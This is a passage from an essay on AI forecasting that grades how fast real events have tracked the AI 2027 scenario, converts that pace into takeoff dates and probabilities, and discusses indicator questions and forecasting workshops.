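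Progress in other abilities is just as uneven. In the slow scenario, AI rarely solves hard research problems. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*, a newsletter from late November 2026, that Anthropic's AI system Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If the proof stands, AI has gone well beyond the slow scenario in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. But the rapid scenario requires AI to shorten research in general from years to months or less. The same newsletter called AI "remarkably bad" at writing, which fits the slow scenario, where novels need heavy rewriting. A week later, in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged OpenAI's newest system intelligent but less useful than before in many ways.

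Household robots may lag further. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard cited a Morgan Stanley analyst, usually optimistic about AI, who did not expect a general-purpose robot for household chores until around 2035. The slow scenario requires less capable robots, but the analyst's date is a reason to doubt that AI will progress as fast in robotics as in mathematics.

### Grading the path of AI 2027

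*AI 2027* can't have a Brier score, because its authors gave it no weight. But its story contains many dated figures, so its authors could measure how fast real events were moving compared with the story. If revenue takes twelve months to reach a level it reaches after eight months in the story, its pace is 8/12, or 67%, of the story's.

When they first graded the story's predictions for 2025, early in 2026, they estimated that overall progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were far behind. The story had them rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

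The average depends on how the grader groups the predictions. The 65% comes from averaging categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those were about computing power, which the AI Futures Project considered too many.

By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. Events may have sped up, but the team had also dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, so the new figure doesn't measure quite the same thing as the earlier one. The new grading included a survey of public attention to AI, where the team made its biggest error. One of the three later suggested leaving the survey out, because public attention doesn't make AI improve faster.

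An article on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% average hides the most important result. *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up its own development, known as research uplift, and the measured pace for research uplift was only 17%. The article argued that benchmark scores and data centre construction had kept the average up.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% came mainly from a wrong starting point. When they wrote the story, they thought AI was already speeding up research more than it was. A later METR trial found that early-2025 AI tools had made programmers slower. To use invented numbers, suppose the story starts with a speed-up of 1.25 times and predicts 1.55 a year later, while the true figure rises from 1.00 to 1.30. Both gains are 0.30, but the true figure ends only 0.05 above the story's starting point, which is 17% of the predicted gain.

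Their reply explains the number but doesn't remove the problem, because research in early 2026 was still getting less help from AI than it does in the story. METR's later findings have weakened the objection more. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the story. Naam disputes that the story as a whole is doing so well, and calculates that its original forecast overstates, by a factor of more than a hundred, the length of real research tasks that AI can complete.

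These percentages compare the actual speed of progress with the speed in the scenario. They are not the probability of the scenario, and they can exceed 100%, as the one for revenue did. They can be used to adjust the scenario's dates. The scenario was published in April 2025, and its takeoff from automated programming to superintelligence runs from the start to the end of 2027, or 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of the pace, those intervals become about 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When the team allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the dates moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

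To get a probability, a forecaster also has to say how uncertain the future pace is. For the takeoff to start by the end of 2028, 21 months of the scenario's events must happen within 45 months, which requires an average pace of about 47%. Suppose two forecasters both expect 65%, with normally distributed errors. The one with a standard deviation of 10 points gives the takeoff a 97% chance of starting by then, and the one with a standard deviation of 30 points gives it 73%.

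Pace also doesn't capture differences in what happens, so a world could match the story's speed exactly and still have a different political outcome. In the story, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it, but the authors judged the real lead among American companies to be two months at most. The story also has China combining its AI projects by mid-2026, and the authors had seen no sign of this.

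### Indicator questions

A publisher can learn something about its weights before 2030. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but says it would have been better if the company had also predicted what would happen along the way. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed making such interim predictions for scenarios by using clusters of short-range questions. Together, the answers give an early sign of which scenario is emerging.

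The programming test in the Bayes example would be a good indicator, because its likelihoods range from 10% to 60%. A question with a likelihood of about 80% in every scenario would be useless as an indicator. The example also implies a forecast of 26.4% for the test question itself, which is the sum of the products. If forecasters who accept the weights give the question a 50% chance, they must disagree with at least one of the likelihoods.

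The answer "no" has likelihoods of 90%, 70% and 40%, so it also changes the weights, lowering the one for rapid progress from 14% to about 8%. The two possible new weights for rapid progress, 32% and 8%, average 14% when each counts in proportion to the probability of the answer that produces it. A forecaster who expects to raise her weight for rapid progress whichever answer she gets should raise it now.

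Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called for a pause in advanced AI development, developed forecasting questions from AI scenarios at a two-day workshop in 2023. They began with four possible worlds in 2030, which differed in how suddenly AI advances, whether one actor or several lead, and whether companies and countries cooperate. Experts named developments that would push the world towards each scenario, and ranked those developments. The organisers then matched policies and forecasting questions to about twenty of the highest-ranked developments.

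In a set of questions about AI hardware policies, workshop participants put the chance of more than ten organisations being at the forefront of AI in 2030 at 51% in one case and 68% in the other. The organisers warned against treating the figures as authoritative because the workshop had about 20 participants and only five or six answered a typical question.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried a related method, described in METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025). They asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to predict AI's acceleration and its effects on society, assuming various results in tests of AI research ability. Forecasters who make these predictions before a result arrives can't decide afterwards that they had expected it.

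The workshop's stories also show why an indicator has to distinguish between scenarios. In one story, the world agrees to pause AI development after terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians. OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025 in this story, which was close to right but about as likely in a world without a pause. China also stays at least five years behind the leading AI systems. The August 2026 update from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead cites an estimate that the gap is about four months. They suspect the true gap is larger, but even a gap of a year or two would be strong evidence against this story.
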